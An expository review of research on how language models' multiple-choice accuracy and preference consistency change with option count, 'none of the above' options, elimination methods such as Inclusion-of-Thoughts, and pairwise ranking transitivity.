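Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, increased the number of wrong options from one to nine on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions that mostly have ten options. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B each lost between 1 and 3 points. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 84.0% to 71.3%. Chance can explain that whole drop, because the model's accuracy corrected for guessing was 68% with one wrong option and with nine, though the researchers cite the drop as a sign that GPT-3.5 was easier to distract.

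The newer models' small losses are not strong evidence of robustness either, because all of them scored at least 94% throughout. Even Llama 3.1 8B was right 95% of the time with ten options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on MMLU-Pro in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, and it reached only 59% on other ten-option questions from that collection. The 300 questions were probably unusually easy, either in themselves or because of the set-up.

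Song and colleagues compared lists of five and 11 options in their study of question formats, which scores reasoning and final selection separately. On arithmetic problems, the longer list made no significant difference to GPT-4o or two small Llama models, but it lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B in some versions of the test. On deduction problems, all five models' scores differed significantly between the two lists and were usually higher with the shorter one.

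On arithmetic problems where the right answer was always one of the listed numbers, Gemma's selection accuracy fell from 67% with five options to 46% with 11, while the share of problems it reasoned through correctly fell only from 61% to 56%. With 11 options, Gemma must therefore have reasoned correctly but failed to select the right answer on at least 10% of problems. The same calculation gives at least 7% for GPT-3.5. With five options, both models selected the right answer more often than they reasoned correctly, so at least some of their correct selections came from luck or from choosing the nearest number.

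### Why the results disagree

*Overwhelmed by Choice* reports falling accuracy across tasks and model families, in lists of up to 640 options, but the size of the fall varies, partly with the task. In an arithmetic problem, a model can work out an answer such as £54 before looking at the options, so the length of the list matters only when it looks for a match. To find a sentence with a spelling mistake, it has to check every option. Even within medicine, GPT-5.2's corrected accuracy fell by about 1 point on MedQA between two and four options, but by 9 points on published clinical cases that ask what the doctor should do next.

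The distractors also matter. With the same 30 Korean sentences and lists of the same length, EXAONE scored 71% in one condition and 14% in the other. But Lee and Son graded difficulty mainly by sentence length and grammar, so this does not show that similarity to the target caused the difference. In the comparison of five and 11 options, the longer arithmetic lists contained more numbers within 5% or 20% of the right answer, and a model that miscalculated slightly or chose carelessly could pick one of them.

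How much accuracy falls with more options also depends on whether the short list already includes the strongest competing option. Rajput and colleagues always included it, and Jev's accuracy fell by only a few points as they added labels, up to a total of 255. Lee and Son drew distractors at random, so a list of four would often leave out the sentences most likely to mislead the model.

Finally, models perform differently on identical lists, as Gemini 3 Pro and EXAONE did. For a single model, the decline in accuracy can be quite regular. Khan and colleagues found that Laya's odds of answering correctly were inversely proportional to the number of wrong options raised to a power of 0.68 to 0.88. Pure guessing gives a power of exactly 1. At a power of 0.8, going from three wrong options to nine would cut accuracy from 90% to about 79%.

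### Training with different numbers of options

Guo, Ge and colleagues tested whether training changes this sensitivity. They took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and randomly removed wrong options to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained separate copies of two models on each of the five versions, including the original, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then tested every copy on all five versions. They also trained copies on questions with a mixture of option counts and ran a smaller test on a 14B model. The corrected figures below are calculated from their raw scores.

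| Model | Options in training | Raw: 2, 10 options | Corrected: 2, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 80.3%, 52.4% | 61%, 47% |
| | 10 | 77.0%, 58.6% | 54%, 54% |
| | Mixed | 80.0%, 57.6% | 60%, 53% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2 | 77.6%, 46.7% | 55%, 41% |
| | 10 | 68.7%, 50.1% | 37%, 45% |
| | Mixed | 71.3%, 49.0% | 43%, 43% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 81.9%, 62.6% | 64%, 58% |
| | 2 | 86.1%, 62.9% | 72%, 59% |
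| | 10 | 83.8%, 67.9% | 68%, 64% |

Training on ten options eliminated the corrected fall in accuracy for Llama and reversed it for Qwen2 7B, but both copies did worse on two-option questions than the copies trained on two options. Part of their apparent robustness therefore came from lower accuracy on short lists. Either kind of training improved the 14B model at both lengths, but most at the length it was trained on. Mixed training was a good compromise for Llama, which came within about 1 point of the best copy at both lengths, but not for Qwen2 7B, which stayed 6 points behind on two options.

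Some of what the models learned was about the answer letters rather than the content of the questions. After training on two options, both smaller models chose A and B too often in lists of ten, presumably because only those letters had ever earned a reward. After training on ten options, they spread their choices almost evenly across the letters.

The quality of the distractors also affected accuracy. When the researchers trained on two-option questions and kept only the wrong option that the model was least likely to choose, accuracy on ten-option questions fell to 49% for Llama and 40% for Qwen2 7B. Keeping the wrong option it was most likely to choose gave 53% and 47%. When the wrong option is easy to reject, training can reward the model for picking the right letter even if its reasoning is wrong.

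Training can therefore greatly reduce the loss of accuracy on longer lists, but the experiment did not compare a model's answers to the same question across lists. A model could keep the same score while changing many of its answers, since a reward for the right letter does not directly penalize a changed ranking. Buchanan and Foster's training objective for portfolios did penalize changed rankings directly, by penalizing changes in the odds.

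## Removing the first choice and comparing the last two

Inclusion-of-Thoughts tests a model's preferences by removing the answer it has just given, asking the question again, and then having it choose between its two answers. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues introduced the method in April 2026 to raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions and to support their claim that many errors come from unstable preferences rather than missing knowledge. The method raises accuracy by a few points but provides weaker evidence about what caused the errors.

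### Three questions instead of one

In the first stage, the model reasons in writing and picks an answer from the full list. In the second stage, the program replaces that answer with the placeholder "none of the options", leaves the other options where they were, and asks again. If the model picks the placeholder, the procedure stops and the first answer is final. Otherwise, in the third stage, the program lists only the two answers the model has picked, and the model's choice between them is final.

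One example asks whether it is easier for humans to survive alone, in the ocean, in a town or in a cave. The model first picks the cave, reasoning that early humans adapted to natural surroundings. When the placeholder replaces the cave, the model picks the town because it has food, tap water and electricity. It also picks the town when asked to choose between the town and the cave.

The model first chose the cave from a list that included the town, then in the third stage chose the town over the cave, which violates the contraction condition. The second answer does not show a change of preference, because the cave was no longer available. However, the shorter list in the third stage also gave both options new letters and positions, and the model wrote new reasoning about them. Either change could have altered the answer even if the two missing options had no influence. Greedy decoding does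 not rule this out, because any change to the prompt can change the reasoning. The third stage also relies on the assumption that a single choice between two options shows how the model ranks them.

Another example, about where to find a toilet that only friends can use, stops after the second stage. After its first answer is removed, the model rejects each remaining place, such as a school, a stadium and a hospital, because anyone can use the toilets there. It then picks the placeholder.

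### Removing the weakest option instead

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Exclusion of Thought*, proposed an earlier method that removes the option the model considers least likely. The program reads the probability of each option letter, drops the lowest and compares the two leaders. If the gap between them is above a threshold, it returns the leader. If not, it asks about the shorter list and repeats the process. The researchers set the initial threshold θ using 5% of each dataset, and it rises as the list shrinks:

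θ_new = θ + (0.85 − θ)(1 − n/N)²

where n is the number of options left and N the number at the start. With an initial threshold of 0.30, removing two of five options raises it to 0.39.

In one example, two balls circle a track, one taking 13 minutes per lap and the other 7, and the task is to find when they will next meet at the starting point. The right answer is 91 minutes, or 1 hour 31 minutes, and the main competing answer is 2 hours 31 minutes. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the published probabilities.

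| Options left | Right answer | Main rival | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 27.8% | −0.13 |
| 4 | 37.8% | 33.4% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 48.6% | 42.9% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 20.1% | 1.38 |

Removing the least likely option moved the log-odds by 0.25 nats, enough to switch the answer. The next removal left the log-odds unchanged, so it only undid some dilution. The last removal moved them by a further 1.25 nats. This is direct evidence of preference instability, but only for one question, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

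Fu and colleagues' broader evidence that models are highly sensitive to distractors is weaker. On GSM8K-MC, a set of school arithmetic problems with four options, removing two wrong options raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 35.6% to 57.2%, but after correction for chance, accuracy was 14% both before and after the removal. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the same removal raised corrected accuracy from 77% to 83%, so chance does not explain the whole gain there.

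Exclusion of Thought raised accuracy by 0.2 to 4.2 points across six models and five benchmarks. Fu and colleagues also point out that models exclude a wrong option more reliably than they select the right one. Blind guessing does too, since with five options it excludes a wrong one four times in five and selects the right one once in five.

Exclusion of Thought, the older method, can discard the right answer if the model ranks it last in any round. Inclusion-of-Thoughts discards it if the model picks it in neither of the first two stages. Exclusion of Thought also needs the model's probabilities, while Inclusion-of-Thoughts needs only its written answers. When a commercial model's probabilities were not available, Fu and colleagues had it write out its eliminations instead, but the rejected options then remained visible to the model and could still influence it.

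Language models have had mixed results when asked to eliminate options in writing. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) reports that they struggle with this kind of reasoning. In *StateSwap* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues asked two small models either which options were right or which were wrong. On a set of MMLU exam questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 65% either way, but the questions it got right only partly overlapped. It answered about 56% of the questions correctly both times, 9% only when asked for the right option, and another 9% only when asked for the wrong ones. These shares are calculated from the two scores and the published overlap between the correct answers.

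### Accuracy and cost

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested Inclusion-of-Thoughts on seven benchmarks. Three cover everyday or elementary knowledge (OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA), two consist of exam questions (ARC and MMLU), and two are mathematical (GSM8K-MC and AQuA). They compared the method with a single reasoning trace, with Exclusion of Thought, and with self-consistency, which samples several traces and takes the most common answer. The table gives each method's average accuracy across the seven benchmarks.

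| Model | Single trace | Self-consistency | Exclusion of Thought | Inclusion-of-Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-2-7B | 75.4% | 74.8% | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| Olmo-2-13B | 78.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 72.3% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.2% | – | – | 87.0% |

(The figures for GPT-4o-mini are recalculated from its seven scores, because the paper prints an average of 86.2% for Inclusion-of-Thoughts. The paper's text also gives 72.9% for Olmo-2-7B, which its own scores contradict.)

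Inclusion-of-Thoughts beat a single trace by about 2 to 3 points on average, and scored higher in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat self-consistency by 2.5 points for Olmo-2-7B, but by less than 1 point for the other two models with both results. Self-consistency did better in four of the six comparisons on mathematics. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues suggest that models often solve math problems without using the options, so they gain more from several attempts at the calculation than from a shorter list of options.

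The main advantage of Inclusion-of-Thoughts over self-consistency is that it uses fewer tokens. With Olmo-2-7B, it averaged 488 tokens per question, compared with 1,005 for self-consistency and 218 for a single trace. Combining Inclusion-of-Thoughts with self-consistency, by taking a vote at every stage, used more tokens and helped on only three of six benchmarks. On the other three, it lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points compared with Inclusion-of-Thoughts alone, although the paper describes the methods as complementary.

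The gain was small on SocialIQA, which has only three options, so the third stage removes just one. The researchers also tried letting the model select three candidates instead of two, which gives the right answer another chance to reach the final list. Average accuracy over two models fell on five of the six benchmarks where they could try this, including a drop of about 3 points on AQuA, and rose by 0.4 points on MMLU.

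All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results do not show how much a current frontier model would gain. The gains for GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the four, ranged from 0.1 points on ARC, where it already scored 94.5%, to almost 5 points on AQuA. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so that gain amounts to about 12 more correct answers.

### Reshuffling the options

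If the method makes preferences more stable, the model's answers should vary less when the options change places. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues shuffled the options five times and measured the entropy of the model's selections, which is zero when it always picks the same answer and rises as its picks spread out. On every benchmark, entropy was lower with Inclusion-of-Thoughts than with a single trace.

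The standard deviation of accuracy fell on five benchmarks, most clearly on CommonsenseQA (from 1.13 points to 0.52) and MMLU (from 0.64 to 0.29), but rose slightly on SocialIQA (from 0.49 to 0.61) and ARC (from 0.50 to 0.53). This measure and the entropy can move in different directions because answer changes that cancel out in an accuracy score still raise the entropy.

Five shuffles are too few to show which method is steadier on any one benchmark. If two methods were equally steady, chance alone would make one standard deviation at least twice the other about one time in five. The fall in entropy is better evidence because it occurred in every case, but a model that makes its final choice from two options has fewer ways to vary than one that chooses from five.

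Averaged over the five option orders, Inclusion-of-Thoughts was 2.3 to 5.8 points more accurate than a single trace on every benchmark, so a lucky order does not explain the gain.

### What the transition codes record

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues label each question with three letters, T for true and F for false, according to whether the model was right at each stage. If the first answer was right, the correct second answer is the placeholder, because the right option has been removed. If the first answer was wrong, the correct second answer is the right option. Two of the eight codes cannot occur. TTF is impossible because the procedure stops after TT, and FFT is impossible because the right option is not in the final pair.

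| Code | First answer | Second answer | Final answer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | right | placeholder | first answer stands | none |
| TFT | right | another option | right | none |
| TFF | right | another option | wrong | loses a point |
| FTT | wrong | right option | right | gains a point |
| FTF | wrong | right option | wrong | none |
| FFF | wrong | wrong option or placeholder | wrong | none |

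If each code stands for its share of the questions, then

first accuracy = TTT + TFT + TFF

final accuracy = TTT + TFT + FTT

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a gain of FTT − TFF. The method helps only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

The gain is therefore a poor measure of instability. If FTT and TFF were each 10%, a fifth of the answers would have changed but the gain would be zero. In TFT and FTF, the model returns to its first answer when it sees the final pair, so its preference is stable whether or not the answer is right. Preferences in FFF can be stable or unstable, because a model may repeat one wrong answer or move from one wrong answer to another. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues treat FFF as a lack of knowledge, but a calculation error or a faulty answer key can also produce it.

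### How many errors did instability cause?

On OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions with four options each, Olmo-2-7B's first answer was right on 404 questions (80.8%) and its final answer on 421 (84.2%). The right answer was among the candidates it selected on 462 (92.4%). Of the 96 questions it first got wrong (19.2%), 58 therefore had the right answer as the second choice (11.6% of the test set). The net gain from first answer to final answer was only 17 questions, or 3.4 percentage points.

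Some of the 58 cases are luck, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the model often knew the answer. A model choosing at random among the three remaining options would have found the right one in about 32 of the 96 cases. The other 26 suggest that the model had some relevant knowledge on many of the questions it got wrong.

But a model can rank the right answer second and still have a stable preference. If it always ranked the cave above the town, it would pick the town once the cave was removed and return to the cave in the final pair, so an FTF case like this is a stable mistake. Only the FTT cases show the model switching from a wrong answer to the right one in the final comparison. There were at least 17 of these, plus one for every right answer that the method changed to a wrong one, and at most 58. By this count, between 18% and 60% of the initial errors were corrected.

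Even an FTT case may have little to do with distractors. In an example from GSM8K-MC, Wendy has shelves with six rows and six columns, and the vaguely worded question asks for 20 more than twice the number of books. Olmo-2-7B first calculates 36 books but selects 360. When 360 is removed, it starts again, doubles the 36 spaces, adds 20 and gets 92, which is the correct answer according to the key. It repeats this calculation in the final comparison. The first trace never reached 92, so the model was not initially undecided between 360 and 92, and the second question gave it another attempt at the arithmetic.

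A useful control would be to ask the model the original question again without removing anything, perhaps with the options reordered, and have it choose between its two answers if they differ. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared their second stage with ways of finding a second candidate that take less computation, such as picking one at random. But they report only how often the right answer was in the final pair, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of removing an option from the effect of asking again.

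They also illustrate instability with Olmo-2-7B's accuracy, which varies with the number of options. But guessing and stronger distractors can lower accuracy without changing the model's preferences, just as dilution can lower the right answer's probability.

### A definition that almost every question meets

The paper's appendix gives a formal definition of preference instability. Let o₁ be the option that the model ranks highest on the full list, and o₂ the option it ranks highest after o₁ is removed. The preference is unstable if

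o₂ ≠ null

The definition takes o₂ from the remaining options and does not mention the placeholder. One of the remaining options always ranks highest, so o₂ is null only if the original list had only one option. Read literally, the definition therefore counts every ordinary multiple-choice question as a case of instability.

The natural fix is to add the placeholder and call the preference unstable when the model picks anything else. This works for a question such as the price of the reduced jacket, where a model that has calculated £54 should reject every other figure. It fails when the question asks for the best option on the list. A model with a stable ranking of cave, town, ocean and alone should pick the town once the cave is gone, because it is the easiest remaining place to survive in.

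Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, provides evidence that a model can become confident in its second choice while the odds between the remaining options stay nearly constant. He tested Jev and two similar products, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists with several correct options, then removed the correct option with the highest probability. On lists that asked which articles of the European human rights convention a case violated, Jev gave the second correct article an average probability of 19% before the removal and 71% after it. For the lists where the remaining options had held at least 10% of the probability between them, simple rescaling predicts 72%, and the measured figure was 71%. Across the three products and three datasets, the average prediction missed by 1 to 13 percentage points.

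The placeholder is also ambiguous. In one AQuA question, a man spends 70% of his income, his income rises by 20%, and the model must find his new expenditure. Olmo-2-7B correctly calculates 84% of the original income, which is not among the options, and picks 64.5%, wrongly stating that the two are equivalent. When the placeholder replaces 64.5%, the model calculates 84% again, finds no matching option and picks "none of the options". The procedure counts this as confirmation of 64.5% and stops. In the model's reasoning, however, the placeholder means that no listed answer is right, which was also true of the original list, where that option was not available.

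### Reluctance to choose "none of the options"

The test also depends on whether the model will pick the placeholder. A model that is confident in its first answer may still avoid "none", and the second stage would then record a rival answer that the model never preferred. In one of the paper's examples, Olmo-2-7B is asked what a person's body does during physical competition and first picks "perform better". In the second stage, it rejects the placeholder as invalid for not naming a specific action and picks "sweat".

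Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, made almost the same change to MMLU questions by replacing the right answer with "None of the above". They had 28 models reason before answering, and average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. GPT-4o-mini, also used in the Inclusion-of-Thoughts study, fell from 89.2% to 48.7%. Even if all its correct "none" answers were on questions it had originally answered correctly, it failed to choose "none" on 45% of those questions. The second stage would count each of these failures as a rival preference.

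The wording also matters. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama chose the right response 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" but only 13% when it was worded "Answer not found". The apparent rate of instability would therefore depend on the experimenter's phrasing.

Those figures include questions that the models could not answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, excluded such questions by keeping only those that a model got right in every repeated run. They then deleted the right option, told the model to abstain if no valid option remained, and said that it would lose a point for a wrong choice but lose nothing for abstaining. On mathematics questions, the models still picked a wrong option between 9% and 46% of the time, with GPT-5 at 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 19%. On mixed-subject questions, the rate was 42% for GPT-5-mini and 33% for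 Qwen3-8B, the only two models tested on them.

The size of the penalty made little difference, but the instruction to abstain mattered. When Kim and Jung mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, the rate on mathematics rose from 9% to 31% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and from 13% to 24% for GPT-5-mini. The prompt for Inclusion-of-Thoughts contains no such warning, but it lists the placeholder as an option, which may make the placeholder easier to choose.

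Listing a "none of these" option seems to help. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the right answers from questions about long passages and added this option. Eleven models, answering with little or no reasoning, still picked a wrong option in 10% to 56% of cases. But when the right answer was present, the models wrongly chose "none of these" in 9% to 27% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, wrongly chose "none of these" more often (18%) than it picked a wrong option when the right answer was missing (10%). In Inclusion-of-Thoughts, if a model's first answer is wrong and it then wrongly picks the placeholder, the procedure stops and the wrong first answer becomes final.

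Models do choose "none" in some cases. Munot gave his three decision models lists without a correct option and added "none of the above". They chose it for at least 93% of the lists when the other options came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, but for only 7% to 37% when the other options were the articles of the human rights convention. The models can evidently use the option, but they often choose a plausible distractor instead, and the second stage leaves plausible distractors on the list.

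The table gathers the main results. Only one of these studies checked that each model could answer the original questions.

| Test without a right answer on the list | Checked that the model knew the answer? | Failed to choose "none" or abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, 28 models on MMLU | No | 65% on average |
| Eltahir and colleagues, long passages | No | 10–56% |
| Kim and Jung, mathematics | Yes | 9–46% |
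| Kim and Jung, mixed subjects | Yes | 33% and 42% |
| Munot, random options | No | 0–7% |
| Munot, human rights articles | No | 63–93% |

A model can also avoid "none" because another option is familiar. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B was right only 3.2% of the time on factual questions where "None of the Above" was correct, and usually picked a well-known name instead. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found a similar pattern in video question-answering models, which gave "None of the above" almost no probability. Removing the right answer hardly lowered their confidence in the option they chose.

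Part of the explanation may be that models learn to follow the format of a question. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) told models to respond only with A or B to sums such as 0 + 0, with 1 and 4 as the options. GPT-4o solved every sum when the right answer was listed, but when it wasn't, the model rejected both options less than 1% of the time, even after a warning that the right answer might be missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both options 99% of the time with the warning and almost never without it. In several model families, versions trained to follow instructions rejected both options less often than the original versions, though there were exceptions. Written reasoning made these rejections much more common in the four models tested with it.

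Tam and colleagues found a much smaller drop in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, presumably because a model that has calculated a number can check whether it is among the options. The token use of Inclusion-of-Thoughts fits this explanation. It used about 1.6 times as many tokens as a single trace on GSM8K-MC and 2.7 times as many on CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model picked the placeholder and stopped early more often on the arithmetic.

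Training can make a model better at choosing "none" when that answer is right but less accurate when it is wrong. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on suitable examples, it chose "None of the above" correctly on 58% of questions, up from 29%. But its accuracy on questions where "None of the above" was a wrong option fell from 64% to 55%. A trained model might therefore look more stable in the second stage only because it says "none" more often. A fairer test would first measure how often a model rejects a list when its known answer is missing, then check whether it picks a rival more often than that rate predicts.

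### Questions with two good answers

Some of the remaining errors probably come from faulty questions. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues took cases where the model had selected the right answer at one stage but ended with a wrong one (TFF and FTF), and asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to judge between the final two options. In some cases, the judges chose the model's final answer over the one in the answer key. Besides the question about happiness and satisfaction at the senior centre, the researchers consider the key mistaken on a question that asks what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, with "find god" and "go to jail" as the final two options.

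They conclude that the method's true accuracy is higher than its measured accuracy. The check only partly supports this, because the judges reviewed the method's losses but not its wins. A question with two defensible answers can also produce an FTT case, when the model moves from one good answer to the other and the key accepts only the second. Reviewing the wins in the same way would probably remove some of them. The judges are also language models, so their agreement with the method's answer may partly reflect shared preferences.

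## Pairwise comparisons as a test of a stable ranking

The last step of Inclusion-of-Thoughts compares one pair of options, once and in one order. A choice from four options shows only which one the model puts first, but comparing all six pairs can show how it ranks all four, or that no ranking fits its answers. Only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers to these six comparisons match a ranking, so we can detect a contradiction without knowing the right answer. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes the same point about choice axioms in general, which can be tested using only the model's own responses, without human feedback.

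### Scores, noise and cycles

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed score, to which chance adds or subtracts something at every comparison. The chooser picks the option with the higher total. Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 uses a slightly different curve, which gives a simpler formula. If the scores are θ_A and θ_B,

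P(A over B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

This is Luce's formula for a list of two. The log-odds of A over B equal θ_A − θ_B, so adding the log-odds of B over C gives the log-odds of A over C. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Then A beats B 73% of the time (1 nat), B beats C 62% of the time (0.5 nats), and A must beat C 82% of the time (1.5 nats). Given the same first two percentages, Thurstone's model also predicts 82%.

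For probabilities, transitivity has a weak and a strong version. The weak version requires only that A beat C at least half the time if it beats B, and B beats C, at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more:

P(A over C) ≥ max( P(A over B), P(B over C) )

The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models both satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

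| A over B | B over C | A over C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 62% | 82% | Fits Bradley–Terry |
| 73% | 62% | 55% | Fits the ranking A, B, C, but violates strong transitivity |
| 73% | 62% | 40% | A cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

A single round of answers can't distinguish these cases. In the first row, one answer per pair produces a cycle about 17% of the time, although the scores never change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such accidental cycles are equally likely in either direction, and they disappear when we take the majority of many answers for each pair. In the last row, one direction is much more common than the other (27% against 4%), and more repeats make the cycle clearer.

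### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. Two factual tasks asked which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders, under four wordings of the prompt and with random letters as labels.

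The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated the shortfall that a single noisy ranking would produce. The simulation assumed only that a wider gap between two items never makes the better one less likely to win, not the full Bradley–Terry formula. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained larger when they analysed each wording and order separately, so mixing prompts does not explain it. In that analysis, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 on the runaway car. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete to spare a male executive, the executive to spare an old woman, and the old woman to spare the athlete.

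A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle like this. Suppose a third of a model's runs follow the ranking A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B. Each run is consistent, but across all runs A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, share of the answers and rate of coin-flip answers. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. This number is 2 when two rankings are used equally often and 1.4 when the split is 90–10.

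| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The figures close to 5 are the least certain because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but not five.

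The mixture predicted the models' answers on unseen pairs better than a single ranking did, mainly for half-lives and the runaway car. This better fit does not establish that a model contains several mechanisms. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, and they acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same pattern. A model with one procedure could also produce cycles if it compared some people by age and others by occupation. The mixture also does not explain every violation. One ranking was enough for OLMo 3 on half-lives, yet its excess there was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study.

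On the factual tasks, the extra rankings seem to reflect patchy knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. About 14% of trios that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 6% of all trios.

### Why the verdict depends on the task and the measure

These violations seem to conflict with the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found in portfolio choices. One difference is that each portfolio consisted of two numbers. Almost any fixed rule for trading return against risk ranks such options consistently. Two jokes can differ in many more ways, and a different feature may stand out in each pair.

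The portfolio measure is also more lenient. It covers only trios in which the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checks only which option the model favours in the third. A model with random preferences would pass half the time. The second row of the earlier table would pass this test but fail Chawla and colleagues' test.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested 16 model configurations on 100 ladders, each with seven outcomes ordered from worst to best. One ladder ranges from a flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The same models also compared each rung with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator's life. Their chance of choosing the rung should never fall as the rung improves, but on average they met this condition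 on only 59.5% of ladders.

Some of these failures may be noise, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. One published example used 20 answers per rung. With that sample size, a model whose true chance of choosing the rung rose evenly from 20% to 80% would show at least one dip more than 70% of the time.

A model can also keep the same order of preference while the strength of its preferences changes with the question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with prices. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, then asked how much the person would pay for a single item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

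If the ranking is stable, the answers should agree. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight A and $330 for flight B, and the flights cost $350 and $300. A is worth $50 more than its price and B $30 more, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to be as good a deal as A. The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would not be mistaken for disagreement.

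No single set of values could reproduce the answers of any of the six models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 41.7% to 87.5% of each model's 48 comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5%. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant differences but the largest average error on hotels, at 45% of the price. Its answers were probably noisier, which makes real differences harder to detect.

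### Contradictions within a run and changes between runs

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied decisions about who should get help first. Three small models compared pairs of households seeking homeless services in St. Louis and pairs of emergency-room patients. For each model, the researchers counted the trios that formed a cycle and converted the count into Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. On long lists it is about

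ζ = 1 − 4r

where r is the share of trios that form a cycle. The coefficients ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of trios were cyclic. Coin flips would give 25%.

A model with few cycles did not always produce the most repeatable ranking. On the records of 698 families, Llama 3 8B had a coefficient of 0.87 and Qwen 2.5 7B had 0.79. But when the researchers built two rankings from separate random samples of the pairs, Qwen's two rankings ordered about 97% of pairs the same way, compared with 94% for Llama's. Contradictory answers can average out to much the same ranking each time, so a stable ranking does not show that the individual comparisons were consistent.

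Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic trios stayed about the same as the list grew. This does not support their conclusion that the models' errors depart from the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which mistakes occur mainly between close cases. They made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the longest one, so a random trio from a shorter list is also a random trio from the whole list. The expected share of cycles would therefore stay constant under any pattern of errors, including Bradley–Terry. In their simulation, the share fell only because each added item extended the range of scores.

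### Position within a pair

The order in which options are listed can produce a consistent ranking even when the model has no preference among them. Suppose every prompt lists its two options alphabetically and the model always picks the first. Its answers will perfectly fit a ranking from A to Z. If we reverse the order in every prompt, its answers will perfectly fit a ranking from Z to A.

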